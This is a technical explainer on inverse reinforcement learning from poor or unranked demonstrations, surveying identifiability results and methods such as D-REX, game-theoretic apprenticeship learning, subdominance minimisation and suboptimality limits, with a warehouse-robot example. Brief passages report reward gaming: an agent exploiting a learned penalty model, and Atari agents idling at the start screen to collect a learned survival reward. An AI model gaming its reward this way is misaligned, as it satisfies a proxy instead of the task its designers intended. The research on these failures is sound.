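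Hiding a relevant feature from the reward network reduced performance similarly. When the network couldn't observe the food, success on the feeding task fell from 97% to 4% because the robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so a reward can require information that the policy doesn't.

Tien and colleagues penalized the policy for departing from the training runs. Performance became even worse because the penalty relied on a second learned model, which the agent could also exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues had better results with a similar penalty, although they used the true reward to choose its strength. The average-error bound supports keeping the policy close to the training runs, but only if the learner can reliably measure how close it is.

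### Changes that no comparison can detect

A better choice of runs to compare could have provided the missing evidence about blocking and driving. But a person could not detect some changes to a reward even by comparing every possible run in the environment without error. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that three kinds of change preserve the order of complete runs.

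| Change to the reward | Why comparisons miss it | When it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying it by a positive constant | Every return changes by the same factor | Never, for choosing the best policy |
| Potential shaping with the same ψ at every starting state | Every return changes by the same amount | If the discount factor changes |
| Any change to steps that no run can reach | No run contains them | If a new environment makes them reachable |

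In a fixed environment, none of these changes affects which policy is best, but for potential shaping this is guaranteed only if the learner trains its policy with the discount factor γ used in the shaping. The shaping terms then cancel along a run. With a different factor γ′, each run keeps an extra (γ − γ′) times the discounted sum of ψ over the states it visits, so the robot may seek out states just because ψ is high there. The discount-factor result is from a short calculation that isn't in the paper.

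Steps that were impossible during the demonstrations are the more practical concern. If the warehouse owner removes a wall, the robot can enter a room that no earlier run could have entered, and the learned reward there depends only on how the learning method extrapolates from the demonstrations.

Skalse and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete for error-free comparisons. These comparisons reveal only the order of the returns, which may not be enough to choose between options with uncertain outcomes. Suppose one route always takes 10 minutes, while a shortcut takes 5 or 30 with equal chance. Knowing that 5 minutes is better than 10, and 10 better than 30, doesn't determine which route has the higher average return.

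With unlimited answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the learner can also infer the sizes of the differences from how often the answers are wrong. Then only the last two changes in the table are undetectable. If the person can also judge short fragments of runs, only the reward for impossible steps stays undetermined. T-REX's clips don't help in this way because their labels come from the full runs.

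Demonstrations also leave an ambiguity in the reward that can matter in a new environment. Suppose an action can lead to two outcomes. Raising the reward for one and lowering it for the other doesn't change what the demonstrator does if the average stays the same. But if the probabilities of the outcomes change, the original and altered rewards no longer have the same average. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward's average could then take any value for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. Noisy comparisons of individual runs resolve this ambiguity, because each run shows which outcome occurred. The ambiguity also doesn't arise if the reward depends only on the current state and action, as the warehouse reward does.

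### Data from several environments or experts

Changing the environment can also provide information about the reward that a single environment does not. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), the learner chooses environments and observes how an optimal agent behaves in each.

If the learner can set the transition probabilities freely, it can design choices that reveal the agent's rewards. It first offers the agent a choice between staying in one state and staying in another, for many pairs of states at once. Each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. For every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. It repeats this with adjusted odds, and each choice halves the range of possible rewards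 for that state.

The number of environments needed grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error in each reward. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough. The result determines the reward up to its scale and an added constant.

Experimenters usually can't redesign the laws of motion, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner that picks from a limited set of environments, such as mazes with movable walls. An agent that always goes to location x in one maze might also value y, but its behavior there doesn't reveal this. A second maze with x far away and y close can show how the agent trades one off against the other. They prove that greedily picking the environment that removes the most ambiguity requires only slightly more environments than the best possible strategy. In simulations on 10 × 10 grids with a maximum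 reward of 10, the best single-environment method still misjudged at least one state's reward by more than 5.

The D-REX paper cites Amin and Singh's work and describes adding noise to a cloned policy as an efficient heuristic for generating demonstrations under different transition dynamics. Random actions resemble a slippery floor, but the comparison is loose because their agent adjusts optimally to each new environment, while the cloned policy doesn't adjust at all. Amin and Singh's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to D-REX.

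In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) study when two experts are enough to identify the reward they share. The experts face different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each maximizes its return plus a bonus for choosing actions more randomly, so we can infer from its policy how much better one action is than another.

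Observing a single expert leaves the value of starting in each state unknown, and any choice of these values gives a reward that explains the expert's behavior. With two experts, both sets of values must give the same reward, which yields a system of linear equations with two unknowns per state. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This matrix depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so the learner can check the condition before observing either expert. On a grid with 100 states, two experts whose moves went astray at different rates were enough.

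If the environment has a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather, no number of experts can fully determine the reward. But the learner may not need the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with experts in two environments produces an optimal policy in a third exactly when watching an expert there would reveal nothing new about the reward. On a grid with random wind, four experts facing different winds were enough to train an optimal policy for other wind patterns, although the reward remained partly undetermined.

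Knowing the features also helps identify the reward. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, with 400 states and a randomly changing productivity level, Rolland and colleagues couldn't identify a general reward from two experts. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the same two experts were enough to identify it exactly.

These results require experts who are optimal in their own environments, which a suboptimal demonstrator isn't. Ranked demonstrations can use the same principle without that requirement, because the weights are the same in every environment. Suppose a second warehouse has its exit beside the loading bay, where careless robots often block it. A person there ranks a run with counts (2, 2, 0) above one with counts (3, 2, 2). This requires c to be below −a/2, so no reward consistent with the rankings leads the first robot to B.

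### What the 2019 experiments can check

Pong was the only one of the nine D-REX tasks in which the learned policy didn't beat the best demonstration. The policy scored −9.5, while the demonstrations averaged 3.7 and the best scored 14.0. The policy's worst game was a 21-point loss, while the demonstrator's worst was a 5-point loss.

The eight successes don't show that Theorem 1's condition held, since a policy can succeed without it, and Brown and colleagues report no measurement of the theorem's quantities. On Pong, the learned policy scored below the average demonstration. The theorem guarantees the opposite when its requirements hold, so, sampling noise aside, at least one of them must have failed, though we can't tell which from the scores. Brown and colleagues' heat maps show that the learned Pong reward responded to the ball and paddles and also to some artifacts outside the playing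 field. Those artifacts could be misleading features like the joint speeds on Reacher, but no experiment tested this.

Some successes did not depend on what the learner inferred from the demonstrations. Comparison agents that received +1 for every step also beat the best demonstration on three of the seven Atari games (Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert). They scored 0 on Enduro and 1 on Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing.

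Brown and colleagues also had to add recordings of doing nothing, which the other demonstrations didn't cover. They added four for each game and ranked them below everything else. Without these recordings, the learned reward was often slightly positive for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting that reward instead of playing. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that ranking inaction last builds in some knowledge of the task and might be wrong in very risky settings where inaction is best.

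## Information that can replace a ranking

Knowledge about a task, like the knowledge that let Brown and colleagues rank inaction last, can sometimes replace a ranking. Behavior alone can't show whether a clumsy courier is trying to make deliveries or sabotage them, so the learner has to assume something, but the assumption doesn't have to be a ranking. A designer may know which features are good or bad, how the demonstrator's mistakes arise, how far the demonstrator is from the best possible performance, or that the demonstrator is improving with practice.

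### Known feature signs

A designer may know that a warehouse robot should make deliveries and avoid collisions without knowing how to weigh one against the other. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) shows how a learner can use this knowledge. It adds to Abbeel and Ng's setting the assumption that the designer knows the sign of each feature's weight. The designer reverses the sign of every bad feature, so that all weights are zero or positive, and scales the weights to add up to 1. In the warehouse, the possible reward weights on deliveries and collisions are then (1 − x, −x), with x anywhere from 0 to 1. The true value of x is 0.4.

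Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game. The apprentice chooses a policy, possibly a mixture, and an opponent then chooses the admissible weights that make it look worst compared with the demonstrator. The apprentice wants the policy that achieves

v* = max over policies π of [min over admissible weights w of w·(Φ(π) − Φ_E)]

where Φ_E holds the demonstrator's average feature counts. This is the largest guaranteed gain again, but with signs instead of a ranking to limit the rewards.

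The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the apprentice has the smallest advantage, so the warehouse robot should maximize the smaller of its extra deliveries and its avoided collisions. If it follows P three quarters of the time and otherwise stands idle, its counts are 3 deliveries and 1.5 collisions, compared with 2 and 2.5 for the average demonstration. With one more delivery and one fewer collision, its gain is (1 − x) + x = 1.0 under every admissible weighting. No policy can guarantee more, because at x = 2/3 even the best policies beat the average demonstration by only 1.0.

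The robot's true return is 1.2, twice that of the best demonstration but less than P's 1.6. A learner that picked an admissible reward and optimized it could do much worse. If x is above 2/3, standing idle is optimal under that reward and has a true return of 0.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order in which the two players move doesn't affect the value of the game. So v* is also the demonstrator's smallest suboptimality gap across all admissible rewards, though the paper doesn't put it this way. The learner can therefore guarantee an improvement exactly when the demonstrator is suboptimal under every one of those rewards.

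### The algorithm and its guarantee

A real environment has too many policies to list, so Syed and Schapire solve the game by adjusting the weights repeatedly. The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights and calculates that policy's feature counts. It then shrinks each feature's weight, with larger reductions for features on which the policy did better compared with the demonstrator. At the end, the apprentice picks the policy from one round at random and follows it.

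In the warehouse, the first policy is P. It beats the average demonstration by 2 on deliveries but only by 0.5 on collisions, so weight moves toward collisions. Once x, the weight on collisions, passes 2/3, the best policy is to stand idle. An idle robot does worse than the average demonstration on deliveries, so weight moves back. After enough rounds, about three quarters of the policies are P and the rest stand idle.

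The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ the apprentice's return is at least

J_E + v* − ε

where J_E is the demonstrator's average return. With n features and no other sources of error, this takes 9 ln n / (2(ε′(1−γ))²) rounds and 2 ln(2n/δ) / (ε′(1−γ))² recordings, where ε′ = ε/3. The warehouse robot can tolerate an ε of almost 1.0 and still improve on the average demonstration. By these formulas, that takes about 2,800 rounds and 7,900 recordings for 95% confidence. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee limits how much better the apprentice can be as well as how much worse, but this one has no upper limit.

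If the features can't express the true reward exactly, the guarantee weakens by 2ε_R/(1−γ), where ε_R is the largest error in any state under the admissible weights that fit the true reward best. This term has the same form as the one in Theorem 1 but excludes the learner's uncertainty about the weights, because the game already allows for every admissible weighting. With v* = 1.0 and γ = 0.9, the learner can still guarantee an improvement if ε_R is below 0.05.

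### Where known signs are not enough

The guarantee fails if a sign is wrong, or if a feature is good only up to a point, as a robot's speed might be. Adding a correct feature can also remove the guarantee. Suppose the designer adds a feature for blocking the emergency exit and correctly marks it as bad. None of the demonstrations blocks the exit, so if blocking were all that mattered, the demonstrator would already be optimal, and v* falls from 1.0 to zero. The apprentice can still choose the same (3, 1.5) policy, which is better unless blocking is all that matters, but the worst-case rule no longer ranks it above a policy that matches the demonstrator.

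If the signs are unknown, the designer could list every feature twice, once with each sign. The apprentice could then guarantee an improvement only by doing better on both a feature and its negative, which is impossible.

Syed and Schapire also describe a version that needs no demonstrations and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return. In the warehouse, that policy is to stand idle, because the opponent can always put all the weight on collisions. The demonstrations, though poor, are useful because they set a standard that an idle robot doesn't meet.

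### Beating every demonstration at once

The game compares the apprentice with the average demonstration. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) aim to beat every demonstration. They describe behavior by cost features, where less is better, and again assume that all weights are zero or positive. One behavior Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature. Its total cost is then no higher for any such weights, even if each demonstrator weighs the features differently.

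In the warehouse, P dominates all four demonstrations, since it has at least as many deliveries as each of them and no more collisions. The robot can therefore be certain that P is no worse than the best demonstration, even without knowing which one is best.

Such a policy doesn't always exist. Suppose a fifth recording shows the demonstrator standing still all day. Only the idle robot avoids collisions completely, so no other policy dominates that recording, and the idle robot doesn't dominate demonstration 4. Ziebart and colleagues therefore minimize what they call subdominance. For each cost feature f, it is

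max(0, α × (policy's f − demonstration's f) + 1)

α sets how much a shortfall on that feature matters, and the method learns it from the data. The 1 is a margin that makes a tie count as a small failure. The method either adds up these values over the features or takes the largest.

If α is 1 for both features, P has a subdominance of 0 against demonstrations 2 and 4, and of 1 against demonstrations 1 and 3, because it ties with those two on collisions. Q's subdominance is 3 or 4 against each demonstration. Once a policy beats a demonstration by the full margin, that demonstration no longer affects training, so very poor recordings have little influence, whereas they would pull down an average.

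The demonstrations that still affect training are called support vectors. With the version that takes the largest value, the learned behavior is guaranteed to dominate, on average, at least a fraction 1 − S/N of new demonstrations from the same population, where S is the number of support vectors and N is the number of training demonstrations. If 40 of 200 training demonstrations are support vectors, the learned behavior dominates at least 80% of new demonstrations on average.

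Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 20 people moving a computer cursor to a target. The method's behavior dominated 78% of the test recordings, compared with 50% for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Removing the slowest recordings from the training data raised the maximum entropy result to at most 72%. These percentages depend on six chosen cost features, based on squared distances, speeds and accelerations. The movement was also smooth and predictable, with known dynamics, which makes the task much simpler than an Atari game.

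Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, train a policy on subdominance without learning a reward first. They assume that people aim for acceptable behavior, not the best possible, and that their standards may change with skill or fatigue. If a demonstration met its demonstrator's standard and the policy has zero subdominance against that demonstration, the policy meets the standard too. This doesn't guarantee a strict improvement on every demonstration.

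### A model of the demonstrator's mistakes

Known signs are enough even without an explanation of why the demonstrator falls short. A learner that has such an explanation can get information from the demonstrator's mistakes. Under the maximum entropy model, for example, a mistake is less likely the more reward it loses.

Suppose that a different warehouse demonstrator chooses among the four policies with probability proportional to e raised to the true return. This calculation is illustrative and doesn't come from a source. The demonstrator follows P 54% of the time, Q 29%, idles 11% and follows S 6%. It is suboptimal, with an average return of 1.12. But under this model, only the true weights (0.6, −0.4) produce these frequencies, so a learner with enough recordings recovers them, follows P and gets 1.6.

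The learner doesn't need to know exactly how reliable a single demonstrator is. If it assumes twice the true reliability β, it infers (0.3, −0.2), which leads to the same policy. But it must assume that β is positive. A negative β describes someone who prefers worse outcomes, and a learner that assumed a negative β would infer the saboteur's reward.

For tasks with many steps, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula from earlier work for every reward that explains a maximum entropy demonstrator:

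r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

The function ν can be anything and, like the policy and the reward, can change from step to step. The ν terms act as potential shaping, so all these rewards rank policies the same way. If the model is correct and the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, the learner can find the best policy in that environment, which outperforms the demonstrator if the demonstrator's mistakes reduce its reward. Shehab and colleagues narrow down the possible rewards by adding assumptions, such as that the reward rarely changes over time.

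The maximum entropy model fails if the demonstrator does worse than chance, as it did in the four original recordings. Ziebart and colleagues add that the model is particularly sensitive to very poor outliers, which often don't reflect the trade-offs that good demonstrators make.

### Demonstrators with different expertise

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) assumes that each demonstrator may have a personal bias in judging the reward and may also have low precision, meaning random choices even given that judgment. The method estimates each demonstrator's bias and precision along with a single shared reward. Demonstrators with higher estimated precision have more influence on that reward.

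The shared reward is hard to separate from the biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations, but that other rewards do too. If the biases are unrestricted, any change to the shared reward fits the data equally well as long as every bias changes by the opposite amount.

Training may still lead the method to a sensible answer. A short calculation that isn't in the paper shows that if all the estimates start at zero and change with the same step size, the shared reward always equals the sum of the biases. It is therefore proportional to the average of the rewards that the demonstrators seem to perceive. Suppose a hurried courier acts on the weights (0.9, −0.1) and a timid one on (0.3, −0.7). Optimizing the first courier's weights leads the robot to follow Q, and optimizing the second's leads it to stand idle. Optimizing their average,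 (0.6, −0.4), leads it to follow P. But if every courier is hurried, optimizing the average also leads to Q. So the method needs the biases to roughly cancel out, which a learner can't check from the demonstrations.

Kim and colleagues construct a case in which a model that lets precision differ between demonstrators fails (the maximum entropy half of Proposition 3.9). The model fixes each demonstrator's precision in advance, from a stated limit on how suboptimal that person is. There are two actions, and the first is better. One good demonstrator takes it, say, 99% of the time, and several bad ones always take the second. If everyone has a precision of 1, two bad demonstrators are enough to make the learned reward favor the second action by 0.71, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and three raise this to 1.

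Trusting the good demonstrator more raises the number of bad demonstrators needed to cause the failure, but doesn't prevent it. With a precision of 10 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for the bad ones, 204 bad demonstrators are enough to make the learned reward favor the wrong action by at least 0.5. As in the ranking example, the data don't fit the model, because a demonstrator with low but positive precision would choose the better action at least half the time. A wrong model of mistakes can therefore be harmful even when one demonstrator is almost perfect.

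### Limits on how suboptimal the demonstrators are

A stated limit on a demonstrator's suboptimality can help the learner rule out rewards without any model of mistakes. In the example, the good demonstrator falls short of optimal by at most 0.01. If a reward favored the second action by more than about 0.01, that demonstrator's shortfall would exceed the limit, so the learner can reject that reward no matter how many bad demonstrators there are.

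*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of information when the learner also observes an optimal expert. In its example, a racing team has recordings of professionals, test drivers and beginners and knows roughly how far each is from the best. A reward is feasible if it makes the expert optimal and keeps every other driver's shortfall within the known limit.

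In the warehouse, if the learner is told only that P is optimal, x, the weight on avoiding collisions, could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.67. If it is also told that Q falls short of P by at most 0.6, which is the true gap, x can't be above 0.4. This matters if the route for P closes, because Q is better than standing idle only when x is below 0.5. Without the limit on the gap, the learner couldn't tell whether to follow Q or stay put.

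Poiani and colleagues show that a suboptimal expert helps only if it takes actions the optimal expert doesn't and the limit on its suboptimality is tight enough to rule out some rewards. They also find that estimating the feasible rewards takes more data than with a single expert. Because the learner already has an optimal expert to copy, their results are useful mainly for understanding the reward or adapting to a new environment, not for beating the demonstrators.

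### Without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert. Their feasible set contains every reward r for which each demonstrator k satisfies

(best achievable return under r) − (demonstrator k's return under r) ≤ ε_k

where ε_k is the stated limit. Each demonstrator adds a constraint of this kind, and the learner keeps the rewards that satisfy all of them.

Suppose the learner knows that the true gaps of the four warehouse demonstrations are 1.8, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. If deliveries are good and collisions bad, x must be between 0.4 and 0.67, and P is the best policy throughout that range (at the upper end it ties with standing idle). The only other reward consistent with this information has weights of (−2/3, 1/3), which penalize deliveries and reward collisions.

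Looser limits allow more saboteurs. If each limit is 0.2 higher, the original saboteur's weights (−0.6, 0.4) are feasible and lead the robot to S. The learner can rule these rewards out if it also knows the signs of the features. Knowing both the signs and the exact limits guarantees that P is among the best policies, without any ranking. The fixed scale also matters, because a reward close to zero satisfies any limit.

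Three theorems describe how the feasible set changes as demonstrators are added, provided that none of the stated limits excludes a reward the learner is trying to recover. By Theorem 3.5, a new demonstrator makes the set strictly smaller if its limit is below u/Z, where u is the share of time it spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited and Z is the number of pairs already visited. Kim and colleagues prove this with a reward that is the same on all the previously visited pairs and zero elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, but the new one falls short by exactly u/Z, so its limit excludes the reward. If Z is 200 and u is 30%, the limit has to be below 0.0015. The number is so small because they scale rewards to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs.

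The other two theorems bound how badly the true optimal policy can score under a feasible reward. Theorem 3.6 states that its shortfall is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

for any mixture of the demonstrators. Here d and d* are the shares of time that the mixture and the optimal policy spend on each state-action pair, ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between them, and ε is the mixture's average limit. This is small only if at least one demonstrator is almost optimal.

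Theorem 3.7 is more relevant to learning from poor demonstrators, because none of them has to be close to optimal. It requires every bad reward, meaning one under which the true optimal policy falls short by more than δ, to conflict with some demonstrator's limit. Specifically, for each bad reward r̃, there must be a demonstrator k and a reference reward r′ that meet three conditions. The true optimal policy is optimal under r′, demonstrator k's shortfall under r′ is within δ of its limit, and the true optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k is larger under r̃ than under r′.

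Under r̃, demonstrator k's shortfall equals the optimal policy's shortfall plus the optimal policy's lead over k. The first term is more than δ and the second is more than ε_k − δ, so their sum exceeds ε_k and the learner rejects r̃. The theorem therefore requires demonstrators whose weaknesses vary enough to rule out every bad reward, and nearly exact limits on their shortfalls.

These bounds don't rule out constant rewards, so the learner still has to choose carefully within the set. Kim and colleagues show that training recovers the optimal behavior if the learner picks a reward from the interior of the set of rewards that make that behavior optimal. They also suggest penalizing actions that no demonstrator took, which keeps the learner from being misled about unfamiliar actions but also discourages improvements that depend on them.

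### Experiments with stated limits

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal walks around it. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal, so adding demonstrators increased coverage, but later demonstrators were no better than earlier ones. The table gives the optimal policy's average shortfall under the learned reward, with one demonstrator and 20.

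| Test | Stated limits | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and coverage both rise | 0.428 → 0.002 | 0.594 → 0.330 |
| Only coverage rises | 0.389 → 0.043 | 0.564 → 0.550 |

The second row is the better evidence for learning from poor demonstrators. The maximum entropy reward barely improved because at any given portal 19 of the 20 demonstrators did the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues gave every demonstrator the same limit of 0.1, so the good results didn't depend on a separate estimate for each. But they measured how the optimal policy scored under the learned reward, not how a policy trained on that reward performed, so the test doesn't show directly that a learner would outperform its demonstrators.

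They also tried the method on a language model that solves arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote a placeholder instead of the name of any other. The learned model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 70.2% of the time on average, and this rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. The maximum entropy model did so 32.3% of the time, which is worse than chance.

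This comparison probably favors the new method. Besides the demonstrations, the method used a baseline answer in which every tool name was the placeholder, and it learned to score the demonstrators above that baseline. The placeholder is also the mistake that every demonstrator made, so the baseline helped to identify that mistake as bad. A designer working with real data may not have such an example of what to avoid.

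The main practical obstacle is setting the limits on suboptimality. A person can often tell which of two runs is better without knowing how good the best possible run would be, but setting a limit requires some idea of the best possible run. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes almost nothing. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data, but that check requires some information about the true reward, which the learner lacks.

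### A demonstrator who is still learning

The order in which demonstrations were recorded can replace a ranking if the demonstrator was improving. If the four warehouse recordings come from a trainee's first four weeks, one per week, and the trainee improved every week, their dates give the full ranking, which is enough to guarantee an improvement on the best demonstration. The noise-generated rankings in D-REX depend on a similar assumption, that behavior gets worse as the noise increases.

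The size of each change can reveal more than the order. Jacq and colleagues (2019) study this setting in *Learning from a Learner*. The following calculation is illustrative and doesn't come from a source. Suppose the observer knows the trainee's policy before and after one round of practice, π₁ and π₂, and that practice makes good actions more common according to the rule

π₂(a|s) ∝ π₁(a|s) × exp(η·Q₁(s,a))

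Here Q₁(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then continuing with π₁, and η is the speed of learning. Taking logarithms gives Q₁ up to an unknown number c(s) for each state. The reward is Q₁(s,a) minus the discounted value of continuing with π₁ from the next state, so

r(s,a) = (1/η) × [log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)) + γE[K(s′)]] + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

where K(s′) = Σ π₁(a|s′) log(π₁(a|s′)/π₂(a|s′)) measures how much the trainee's choices in the next state changed. The unknown c acts like potential shaping and η only changes the scale, so neither affects which policy is best. The observer can work out the optimal policy from two poor ones.

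Suppose a trainee starts by choosing each of the four warehouse policies a quarter of the time. After one round with η = 0.5, the trainee follows P 40% of the time, Q 29% and S 13%, and idles the other 18%. The trainee's average return is still only 0.85, but P's share has grown the most, so the observer follows P and gets 1.6. A saboteur's choices would instead have shifted toward S.

The calculation needs accurate estimates of both policies. If the observer knows the trainee's starting policy, about 170 recordings from after the practice are enough to establish with 95% confidence that P gained more than Q. With slower learning (η = 0.1), about 5,600 are needed. A trainee who has stopped improving provides no new information of this kind. If the trainee is getting tired or picking up a bad habit, the rule assigns a high reward to the behavior that is becoming more common, even though it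 is worse.
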